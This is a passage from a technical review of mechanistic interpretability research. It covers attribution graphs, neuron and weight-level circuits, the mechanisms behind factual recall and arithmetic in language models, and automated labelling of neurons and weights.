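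2. They run the original model on a prompt and record the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's version. They add these differences back as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no explanation themselves.
3. They freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at the values from that run, so that features influence each other in a simple, additive way.
4. They calculate the influence of every active feature on every later one, then remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.

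A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers, so it can replace a chain of features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, contains a path of seven steps in which every feature stands for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merges them into features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. However, the ordinary version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, and if the original model does the same, the simpler graph leaves it out.

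Freezing attention in the third step means that each edge in the graph has a definite strength:

influence of *s* on *t* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

Here *a*ₛ is the activation of feature *s*, and *w*ₛₜ combines all the fixed routes from *s* to *t*. On a given prompt, a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its total input, but *w*ₛₜ usually changes between prompts because the attention patterns change.

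### A graph for one acronym

When Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it continued with "DAG". In the graph, features that respond to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for writing that word's first letter in the right place. These lead to features for writing "DA" and then "DAG". Other features register that the text is in the middle of an acronym.

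This description is much simpler than the graph. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and capitalisations, and the researchers merged them by hand into one "supernode" because all three do the same thing here. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

They tested the graph by reversing the sign of the features in one supernode and measuring what happened to the others. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "DA", as the graph predicted. Reversing the single feature for an "A" in second place barely changed the output, and they had to set it to minus five times its original value to get an effect. They often needed exaggerated changes like this, and suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

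The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, even though the model has to account for the "N" that is already there. The researchers think the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph doesn't show.

### How much the graphs leave out

One measure of coverage is how often the model predicts the same next token when the transcoder is substituted in, without error nodes to correct it. For the 18-layer model, a replacement with 10 million features matched the original on 50% of test prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because the researchers had left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match exactly, but only by filling in whatever the features missed.

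Claude 3.5 Haiku was harder to reproduce than the small 18-layer model. Its transcoder had 30 million features, with about 235 active on a typical token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The small model's transcoder had only 10 million features, with 88 active per token, but its error was lower, at 11.5%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers trained the two transcoders somewhat differently.

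Even a small error can amount to losing much of what a model has learned. In the 2024 paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. The loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. Under the illustrative scaling law used earlier, this would raise a loss of 2 to about 2.24. That still recovers 97% of the difference from blind guessing, but 10% of the compute falls far short of Greenblatt's 90%.

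Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the replacement model responds to changes as the original does. They altered a feature's activation in both models and compared how the change spread. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The differences grew considerably over later layers. The graphs were a better guide for features close together. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model.

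Graph size is a separate problem. Before pruning, a graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges, but still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers show the trade-off for another acronym, "IASG". The last column gives their score for how much of the input to important nodes comes from features and tokens still in the graph.

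| Influence on the output kept in pruning | Nodes left | Input accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 87% |
| 90% | 137 | 83% |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 70% |
| 70% | 27 | 58% |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 12 percentage points, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 4. The diagrams in the published case studies are simpler than any of these graphs. The researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour those diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

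The researchers report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes. According to Anthropic, a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits even for a prompt of tens of words, whereas modern models reason over thousands. Each graph explains one token. At three hours per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take a researcher about a year and a half of full-time work, even if the graphs did not grow with the length of the text.

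Researchers also have to train a transcoder once for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on an H100 chip for an open model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. The second estimate assumes more features and more training text, so the increase is not due to model size alone.

### Where the graphs fail

Many of the failures come from freezing attention. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the model predicts "Sally" by induction. The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, although earlier methods had explained that step in small models.

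The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the "B" in the list of options but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then experimented by hand and found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but they describe the rest of their account as conjecture. Lieberum and colleagues had already explained more about attention in Chinchilla, but with much larger nodes.

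A feature-level account of attention is possible in principle. If features *i* and *j* have activations *f*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ at the query and key tokens, and directions *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ, a head's attention score is roughly

Σ *f*ᵢ *g*ⱼ (*d*ᵢᵀ *M* *d*ⱼ) (over all pairs of features *i* and *j*)

where *M* combines the head's query and key weights. With 235 active features at each token, there could be about 55,000 pairs to consider for one head and one pair of tokens. Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method of this kind later in 2025 and applied it to cases such as "Aunt Sally". It explains a step that the original graphs skipped, but at the price of a longer explanation.

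Unusual inputs cause a different failure. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the refusal to its source. The transcoder had learned its features from more ordinary text. This gap matters if many of the risks lie in rare situations, as Hendrycks and Hiscott argue.

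The graphs also show only active features by default, but sometimes a behaviour depends on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer about somebody it didn't know, a researcher would have to pick out the "can't answer" features from tens of millions of inactive ones and find out why they were inactive.

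Larger transcoders would reduce the errors but might not make the explanations simpler. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A general statement such as "the model is about to write 'during'" therefore has to refer to a group of features, which a person must put together.

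### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers turned to features because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret and circuits made of neurons seemed too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the second reason in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Using the subject–verb tests from Marks and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, they found that circuits of about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, and that ablating those neurons removed nearly all of it.

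Earlier comparisons had used the numbers an MLP block adds to the residual stream, each of which mixes many neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons themselves, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's effect by treating the model's nonlinear steps as linear for the sentence in question, which gave better results and took one backward pass instead of ten. With both changes, neurons did about as well as autoencoder features, without any error nodes.

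Ameisen and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that transcoders clearly beat neurons. But their comparison dropped every neuron with an activation below a threshold, and Arora and colleagues object that this did not fairly test neurons in the same tracing method. The two teams also measured different things on different models. Arora and colleagues' newer result weakens one argument for autoencoders, but the neurons in a small circuit may still lack clear meanings.

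Finding the connections was harder than finding the neurons. The researchers ranked the edges between the 1,000 most important neurons. They needed about 100,000 edges to recover just over 80% of the model's preference, even though the behaviour is just a choice between two forms of a verb. The circuit also contains only MLP neurons, so it doesn't explain how attention heads carry information from the subject to the verb.

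They then repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Llama, the method picked out 257 neurons, after the researchers had excluded 12 by hand. They chose 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". These groups matched the ones Anthropic had found in a different model. Scaling a group's activity up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, made it name the capital of another state.

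Changing the activity of a single neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of 50 questions of this kind. This is good evidence that the model works out the state first. But the 23 neurons are fewer than a tenth of those the method found, and the researchers chose them because they made sense. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. *ADAG* (2026), by the same team, automates grouping and describing the neurons.

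### Splitting up the weights

Another approach starts from a model's weights instead of its activations. Yan and colleagues, whose factorised GPT-2 was discussed earlier as a lower-compute alternative to sparse training, also compared their method with transcoders. They replaced one MLP matrix at a time and compared circuits only where the two replacements were almost equally accurate. Their circuits needed fewer edges than the transcoder circuits to preserve a behaviour, and fitting their replacement took less than 1% as much text.

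Part of that advantage comes from how they count edges. Each nonzero weight is one edge, and a transcoder feature typically has a nonzero weight for every channel, while their units are sparse by design. In a control experiment that supports this reading, they split the same matrix exactly into units with no zeros, and the circuits needed more edges than with the sparse units. The method does produce circuits with fewer connections, but a reader still has to find out what each unit means.

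The researchers looked at six of the highest-ranked units in GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a date range. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. The researchers also found that some units affect each other through the MLP's nonlinear step, and they caution against treating every unit as independent or as having one meaning. Making the units sparser shrank the circuits further but made the replacement less accurate, which is much the same trade-off as with attribution graphs.

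Parameter decomposition also splits up the weights, but it lets the set of active pieces vary with the input. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

*W* ≈ Σ *u*ᵢ *v*ᵢᵀ

in which each piece reads one direction and writes another. A trained selector then predicts which pieces a given input needs. The hope is that each piece corresponds to one mechanism, so that a researcher would only have to explain a few of them for any one input. Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues published a version in 2026 that can cover anything from one matrix to a full language model.

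Yan and colleagues tried parameter decomposition on one matrix of GPT-2 small, but its accuracy levelled off too far below the original model's for a fair comparison of circuits. A variant they trained to match the matrix's outputs reached the required accuracy, but its circuits needed more edges than those from their own method. Because Yan and colleagues developed a competing method and tested only one matrix, this is weak evidence of how well parameter decomposition could work on a whole model.

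### Circuit sizes side by side

The sizes in the table below are not comparable, because the nodes range from a whole MLP block to one neuron at one token, and each study measures the share explained in its own way.

| Study | Model | Behaviour | One node | Circuit size | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Choosing the indirect object | Attention head | 26 | 87% of the preference for the right name, with MLP blocks left on |
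| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla 70B | Giving the letter of the right answer | Attention head or MLP block | 45 | 80% of direct contributions in favour of the right letter |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | Completing "IASG" | Mostly features at one token | 55 | 70% of the input to important nodes |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Making a verb agree with its subject | Neuron at one token | About 200 | Nearly all of the preference for the right form |
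| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Naming a state capital | Neuron at one token | 257, of which 23 interpreted | Not measured |

The circuits rank differently by size when measured in weights instead of components. The 26 heads in GPT-2 small's circuit contain about 5 million weights, and the 32 heads in Chinchilla's contain about 134 million, not counting that circuit's 13 MLP blocks. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has about 12,000 weights, so the circuit of 200 neurons could have up to 2.5 million, not counting the attention heads it depends on. At fifty weights a page, that would fill 49,000 pages. By comparison, the circuit for closing a string in a weight-sparse model has nine weights.

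## Factual recall and arithmetic: searches for a simple mechanism

Gao and colleagues raised the pessimistic possibility that capable models do some tasks in ways that no simple description captures. The most direct evidence comes from factual recall and arithmetic, where researchers looked for a compact mechanism inside a language model. They gave up the search on factual recall and have published two accounts of arithmetic that seem to conflict.

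### Looking up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain how a model's neurons store facts. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the open model Pythia 2.8B continues with "basketball". The team studied 1,500 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. An athlete's name rarely indicates the sport, so the model must have memorised most of the answers.

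The researchers first narrowed the problem to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total. For a two-token name, the model's first two attention layers bring the first name to the position of the surname. The five MLP layers then turn the pair into an activation from which the athlete's sport can be computed with a linear formula. On a filtered set of names, the result is correct 86% of the time.

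The layers can't just add up evidence from each half of the name. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but that is no reason to think that a Michael Duncan does. Something has to respond to the combination, and a single neuron can do this by computing

ReLU(*m* + *j* − 1)

where *m* is 1 if the first name is Michael and *j* is 1 if the surname is Jordan. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else. One such neuron per athlete would be easy to read, but the team expected the model to know more facts than it has neurons to spare. They therefore tested a version with superposition, in which each neuron detects several names and directly writes out everything the model knows about those people.

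Google DeepMind's tests contradicted three predictions of this hypothesis:

- The five layers should work independently. In fact, cutting the connections between them hurt performance.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. A neuron's importance for one fact said almost nothing about its importance for another. The one moderate correlation was between two facts whose answers are both years.
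- The neurons that write the sport should detect the combination of names themselves. The team measured how much more a neuron responds to the full name than its responses to the two halves would predict. For the median neuron, only 23% of this excess arose in the neuron's own nonlinear step. Earlier layers had already combined the names.

They then tested a hypothesis borrowed from computing, called hash and lookup. The early layers would scramble each name into a code unlike that of any other name, even one with the same surname, and later layers would read the sport from the code. If the early layers only scrambled names, a classifier trained to predict the sport from their activations should do no better than chance. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. These layers also gave larger outputs for names the model had learned than for other names, which pure scrambling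 would not do.

Other evidence was more favourable to the hypothesis. The MLP outputs lost most of the additive structure of the two names, as scrambling would require. A weaker version, in which the early layers mostly scramble but also store some facts, may therefore be right, but the team found it extremely hard to falsify.

One neuron seemed to indicate whether an athlete played baseball. It was more active for a baseball player than for another athlete 89% of the time, and fixing its activation at the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on Wikipedia text it also responded to the word "External" in "External links". After six or seven person-months, the team essentially gave up on understanding the mechanism at the level of neurons.

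### Why a lookup table may have no steps to explain

Google DeepMind then argued that there may have been no circuit explanation to find, because such an explanation needs intermediate steps with a general meaning, such as "the greeting contains a name" in the business-letter example. In pure memorisation, knowing the other answers doesn't help with a new case. If a general feature of names predicted the sport, a model could use it to guess the sport of an athlete it had never seen, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation.

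On this view, each neuron is just a column of arbitrary numbers, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the network adds up thousands of these columns. That description is exact, but a reader learns no more from it than from the table of athletes and sports.

This is close to being true by definition, so the open question is whether real tasks fit the definition. The athlete task doesn't quite fit, because the surname alone allows better guesses than chance, and the cultural origin of a name might help too. Google DeepMind calls such cases memorisation with rules of thumb. English plurals are a clearer example, because adding "s" usually works but a model has to memorise "children". An explanation could describe the rule in readable steps but would have to list the exceptions.

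The argument also leaves open how a network organises its lookup. Each neuron could be a weak guesser, for instance, with the network adding up their votes. The team's difficulty was that whenever they ruled out one hypothesis of this kind, there were many similar ones to try next. They also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers, where no rule of thumb could exist, and found these no easier to interpret. (They left the details out of the write-up because the results were all negative.)

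Later work has made more progress on how models retrieve facts than on how they store them. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found that several independent mechanisms each favour the right answer, and that their contributions add up.

Other researchers have tried building a lookup instead of analysing a trained one. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for constructing an MLP that stores a chosen set of facts without training. Another group set the weights of a small network by hand so that it memorised random labels. At 90% accuracy, its capacity grew with size almost as fast as a trained network's, but it held about a tenth as many facts. When the group trained the output weights, the gap narrowed to a factor of 3.5. So a network can store unrelated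 facts by a method that people can describe, though nobody has shown that training produces a similar one.

### Arithmetic as a bag of rules

Unlike factual recall, arithmetic can be done with short algorithms that children learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models use such an algorithm. They tested Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J (an older open model with 6 billion parameters) on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300.

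In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final token, and the MLP blocks from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. The circuit kept 96% of the model's score for the right answer when everything except these heads and all the MLP blocks was set to average values. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons per layer in the later MLP blocks were enough for high performance, or about 3,200 neurons in total. Close to half of the neurons in each operation's set are unique to that operation.

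Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule. One fires when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Another fires when either number in an addition leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. Each rule narrows down the answer a little, and together they usually favour the right number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

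They sorted the neurons automatically. For a rule that applies to *k* prompts, they took the *k* prompts on which a neuron was most active (or, for rules about the result, contributed most to the right answer). If the rule covered at least 60% of these, they assigned it to the neuron. By this test, 91% of the neurons follow at least one rule. The threshold is loose, though, since up to 40% of a neuron's top prompts can fall outside its rule.

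Ablating the neurons affects accuracy roughly as the rules suggest. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that rule covers, and by less on other prompts. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the prompt, brought accuracy close to zero. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that ablating such neurons leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

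These results don't establish how much accuracy the rules account for. The 96% is for the whole circuit, including neurons that fit no rule, and ablating a neuron doesn't test whether its label is complete. The rules also explain mistakes poorly. Prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong matched more of the rule-following neurons, on average, than prompts it got right. The neurons' combined contribution towards the right answer was only slightly weaker on the prompts the model got wrong.

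### Arithmetic as rotation

Four months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described an algorithm in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sums of numbers from 0 to 99 and found that the models represent a number *a* approximately as

*a* **u** + Σ [cos(2π*a*/*T*) **v**_T + sin(2π*a*/*T*) **w**_T] (over *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100)

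where **u**, **v**_T and **w**_T are fixed directions in activation space. The number therefore has a position on a line and on several circles at once, a shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix.

To add two numbers, a model could add their angles on each circle, as tiny networks do for modular addition. For 37 and 25, the circle with a period of 10 gives the last digit, 2, and the circle with a period of 100 gives the last two digits, 62. The line distinguishes 62 from other numbers with the same last two digits, such as 162.

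To test the representation, the researchers changed the first number in a sum given to GPT-J, then replaced the new number's activation. Inserting the original number's real activation raised the original answer's score by 8.3. An activation built from the formula raised it by 7.2, and one built from the same number of directions chosen by a standard statistical method raised it by 6.1. The formula did worse than the statistical method at dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

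When GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move both numbers to the final token. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons (4,587) are enough for the model to get 80% of the prompts right. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these neurons' inputs with values from fitted sine waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

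They could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. They suspect that the MLP blocks use identities like the one for cos(*a* + *b*), but they saw only the inputs and outputs of that step. They also say that a model may combine this algorithm with others, particularly Llama 3.1 8B, where the representation of the sum had less effect on the answer.

### How far the two accounts agree

The two accounts may often describe the same neurons. If a wave has a period of 5, its peaks fall on every fifth number, so a neuron that fires only near the peaks responds to numbers with a particular remainder after division by 5. Nikankin and colleagues would describe that neuron with a rule about remainders, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it with a period and an angle. A rule about an interval could come from combining a slow wave with the line.

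*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) supports this reading. It identified 28 neurons in one layer of a Llama model that matter for addition. They fall into groups, each of which responds to waves of a particular period and writes waves of the same period to the residual stream. Removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The neurons that matter for problems about months and weekdays are all among these 28. This reuse suggests a shared procedure for adding, although Nikankin and colleagues found much less overlap between the four arithmetic operations.

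The remaining disagreement is about whether a common principle explains how the neurons' contributions fit together. In tiny networks for modular addition, Yip and colleagues showed that each neuron supplies one rectangle in the estimate of an integral. Someone who catalogued those neurons one at a time might also have reported a collection of separate rules. Nobody has found an equivalent principle in a language model, so part of what these models do may still be a collection of unrelated shortcuts.

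Models may also differ in how they add. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites evidence that some 7-billion-parameter Llama models add digits column by column and carry between columns. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Google's Gemma 2 9B receives each digit as a separate token and so must have some extra method to combine them.

### Telling facts, rules and algorithms apart

A huge circuit can result from many unrelated facts, many overlapping rules, or a short algorithm that researchers have not recognised, and each needs a different explanation.

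| What the model has learned | A useful explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Many unrelated facts | The list of facts, and where later layers can read them | Other examples don't help with a new one, and the storage needed grows with the number of facts |
| Many overlapping rules | Each rule, the inputs it covers and how the rules combine | Removing one rule's neurons mainly hurts the inputs it covers |
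| A short algorithm | The steps, and the quantities that pass between them | Changing one of those quantities changes the answer as the algorithm predicts, even on new inputs |

The athlete task mostly fits the description of unrelated facts. For arithmetic, there is evidence for both rules and an algorithm, and the evidence for one doesn't rule out the other. A more decisive test would be to predict, from each account alone, which sums a model gets wrong. The circuit for counting brackets in a weight-sparse model passed a similar test.

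Good performance on unseen inputs suggests that a network has learned something general, even if no one has found it yet. With modular addition, researchers knew which sums the network had never seen, but they rarely know this for a language model trained on a large part of the web. It is also hard to rule out an algorithm that researchers have not recognised, because the only conclusive evidence would be finding it.

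### What these cases imply for complex behaviour

A task can lack a short mechanism and still have a readable description. A list of 1,500 athletes and their sports, with one athlete per line, fills 30 pages. If the three sports were equally common, the sports alone would take about 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes, to store without the names. The five layers that look them up contain roughly 250 million weights, though these also store many other facts. No explanation of unrelated facts can be much shorter than the list, but a reader can check each entry without understanding the others.

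In the arithmetic studies, the length of an explanation depends heavily on what it covers. The rotation algorithm takes a paragraph to describe. But Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula has 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron, or about 124,000 for the 4,587 neurons. At fifty a page, these numbers would fill nearly 2,500 pages, while a table of all 10,000 sums would fill 200. One line for each of Nikankin and colleagues' 3,200 neurons would take 64 pages per operation. A reader could look up which rules apply to a particular sum, but would have to add up their effects to know whether the model gets the sum right.

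Failure to find a mechanism is also weak evidence that none exists. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models do arithmetic without a robust algorithm, but a partial description of one appeared a few months later. The athlete study used 1,500 facts to investigate 50,000 neurons, so many accounts could have fitted the data. The team didn't try sparse autoencoders, which they doubted would help because a list of features doesn't explain how the weights compute them.

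However, the researchers had advantages that they would lack with more complex behaviour. They knew the right answer to every question, and Kantamneni and Tegmark knew from work on tiny networks what kind of algorithm to look for. Nobody has similar candidate algorithms for finding the flaw in a legal argument, for example. That task probably draws on memorised cases, rules of thumb and some general method of reasoning, and a researcher who found a large circuit for it would first have to work out which parts of the circuit handled each of these.

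Google DeepMind's team suggested treating factual recall as a black box and explaining what later layers do with the facts. This would greatly shorten explanations if complex behaviour consists mainly of readable steps applied to looked-up facts, but would help much less if the steps are thousands of overlapping rules, as they may be in arithmetic.

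## Using language models to label neurons, features and weights

Nikankin and colleagues could sort thousands of arithmetic neurons automatically because they knew which rules to look for, such as ranges and remainders. Nobody has such a list for most of what a language model does. Researchers have therefore automated the descriptions too, using language models to write them for neurons, for the features of sparse autoencoders and, in 2026, for single weights. This is the simplest kind of automated interpretability, because each part can be labelled without working out how the parts fit together.

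### How automated labelling works

Most versions follow the same four steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and collect the passages where the part is most active.
2. Show these passages to a language model, the labeller, and ask what they have in common. Its answer is a short description, or label.
3. Give the label and some new text to a second model, the predictor, which has not seen the activations. It uses the label to predict where the part will be active.
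4. Compare the predictions with the real activations and turn the match into a score.

The third step is necessary because a language model can write a plausible label for almost anything. The easier version of this step is detection, in which the predictor decides whether the part will be active anywhere in a passage. The harder version is simulation, in which it predicts how active the part will be at every token.

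A common score for simulation is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. Suppose that a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4, and that the activations predicted from its label are 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.875, which is high even though the label completely misses the weaker response.

Neither form tests whether the part affects what the model writes, and even a perfectly predictable neuron could have no effect. To rule that out, researchers have to combine labelling with ablation.

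### OpenAI's attempt on GPT-2 XL

OpenAI tried automated labelling on a large scale in 2023. It applied the method to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). Nick Cammarata, who started the project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the project found about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That is roughly 5,200 neurons.

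People did no better at the time. Bricken and colleagues had someone rate the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

These results could have arisen either because most neurons had no simple meaning or because the labels and tests were poor. Much of the field took the first view and turned to sparse autoencoders.

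The difficulty was that the project had no trustworthy label for 98% of the 307,200 neurons. The length of the labels was manageable. At ten words each, labels for all the neurons would come to about 3 million words, or 6,000 pages, and a reader could still look up any single neuron.

### Labels for single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied automated labelling to single weights, the smallest possible unit. They asked on which tokens removing a given weight changes the model's predictions. They studied four models: Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse Python model, Drori's pair of sparse and dense story models, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. They sampled only nonzero weights, all from MLP layers, because weights that are exactly zero need no explanation.

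They set each weight to zero, one at a time, ran the altered and original models on the same text, and measured how much the two predictions differed at every token. They gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, the tokens that made up 90% of the total difference, with eight tokens of context on either side. Gemini wrote a short Python function, called a predicate, that returns true or false for any token in a text. For example, one predicate is true when the token is "import" or "from". They generated 100 candidates for each weight and kept the highest-scoring one.

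The score depends on four measurements of the model's loss. *L*₀ is the loss of the intact model, and Δ*L* is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed everywhere. *L*_f is the loss when the weight is removed everywhere except where the predicate *f* is true, and *L*_¬f is the loss when it is removed everywhere except where *f* is false. Then

recovery = 1 − (*L*_f − *L*₀) / Δ*L*

inverse = 1 − (*L*_¬f − *L*₀) / Δ*L*

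score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

If the predicate is right, restoring the weight only on tokens where the predicate is true repairs nearly all the damage, so recovery is close to 1. Restoring the weight only on the other tokens repairs almost nothing, so inverse is close to 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count a weight as interpretable if its best predicate scores at least 0.75 and is true on at least one token but no more than half of all tokens.

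Suppose that a weight in a Python model matters at the tokens "return" and "yield". (The weight and its numbers are invented.) The intact model has a loss of 2.3400, and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410, so Δ*L* is 0.0010. The labeller proposes three predicates:

| The predicate is true when the token is | Share of tokens | *L*_f | *L*_¬f | Recovery | Inverse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
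| "return" | 1% | 2.3404 | 2.3406 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "return" or "yield" | 1.2% | 2.3401 | 2.3408 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| anything with a lowercase letter | 60% | 2.3400 | 2.3410 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

For the second predicate, recovery is 1 − 0.0001/0.0010 = 0.9 and inverse is 1 − 0.0008/0.0010 = 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the weight passes. The first predicate is too narrow. The third has a perfect score but covers more than half of all tokens, so the coverage rule excludes it.

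That rule also makes it hard for a predicate to pass by chance. A predicate that is true on a random 40% of tokens would repair about 40% of the damage and score about 0.4, so no random predicate within the limit should score much above 0.5. However, a vague predicate that is true on 45% of tokens can still pass if the weight's effects all fall on those tokens, and a reader would learn little from it.

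### How many weights pass

With 100 candidate predicates for each weight, some will fit the text they were written from by chance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore split their text into 12 slices, wrote and chose the predicates on one slice, and tested the chosen ones on the others. Their strictest measure, the robust rate, counts a weight only if its average score over ten new slices reaches 0.75 and is reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

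| Model | Same text | One new slice | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models' advantage grows as the test gets stricter. The rate for Pythia-70m is about a third of the rate for the sparse Python model on text the labeller had seen, but less than a thirtieth on the robust measure. Nearly all the labels that seemed to work for Pythia-70m therefore depended on the particular text. Any study that scores labels on the passages used to write them risks counting such labels as successes.

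The paper's abstract gives a higher range for the sparse models, 12% to 31%. None of the three measures in the table produces that range, and the paper doesn't explain it. The range is closest to the figures for weights with a large effect on the loss. According to the introduction, up to 20–30% of those weights are interpretable in the sparse models, and roughly a quarter of them pass the robust test. For nonzero weights in general, the relevant rates are 15% and 9.6%.

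Most of the nonzero weights in these sparse models still have no label. The paper also concludes that the great majority of parameters have explanations, but this is true only because it counts the zeros, which make up 98% or 99% of the weights.

Some of the weights that failed may be interpretable by a better labeller. When the researchers repeated the labelling with three other language models, the share of weights that passed varied by up to 30 percentage points and was higher with stronger labellers. The ranking of the four models being studied stayed the same. The pass rates are therefore a reasonable way to compare models, but each rate also depends on which language model wrote the labels.

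The results also depend on what kind of description is allowed. One weight in the circuit for closing a string stops the model from predicting a closing quote too early. A predicate that looks only at the current token can't tell whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string, and the best one scored −0.98. When predicates could look back up to eight tokens, the best score rose to 0.83. Most of the predicates in the study check a single token, and none tracks anything over a longer stretch of text. A weight that depends on whether a passage is about a person, for instance, would fail even if its role were simple to state in English.

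Labels for weights can correct labels for neurons. One neuron in Drori's sparse model is most active on verbs of speech such as "announced" and "whispered", so a labeller would probably call it a speech-verb detector. It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers labelled the 20 with the strongest effects. Six of these raise its activity on speech verbs, while others lower it on "thought" and "believed", on "would" and "could", or at commas and full stops. But some of these labels score well below 0.75, and the other 66 weights had effects too small to measure.

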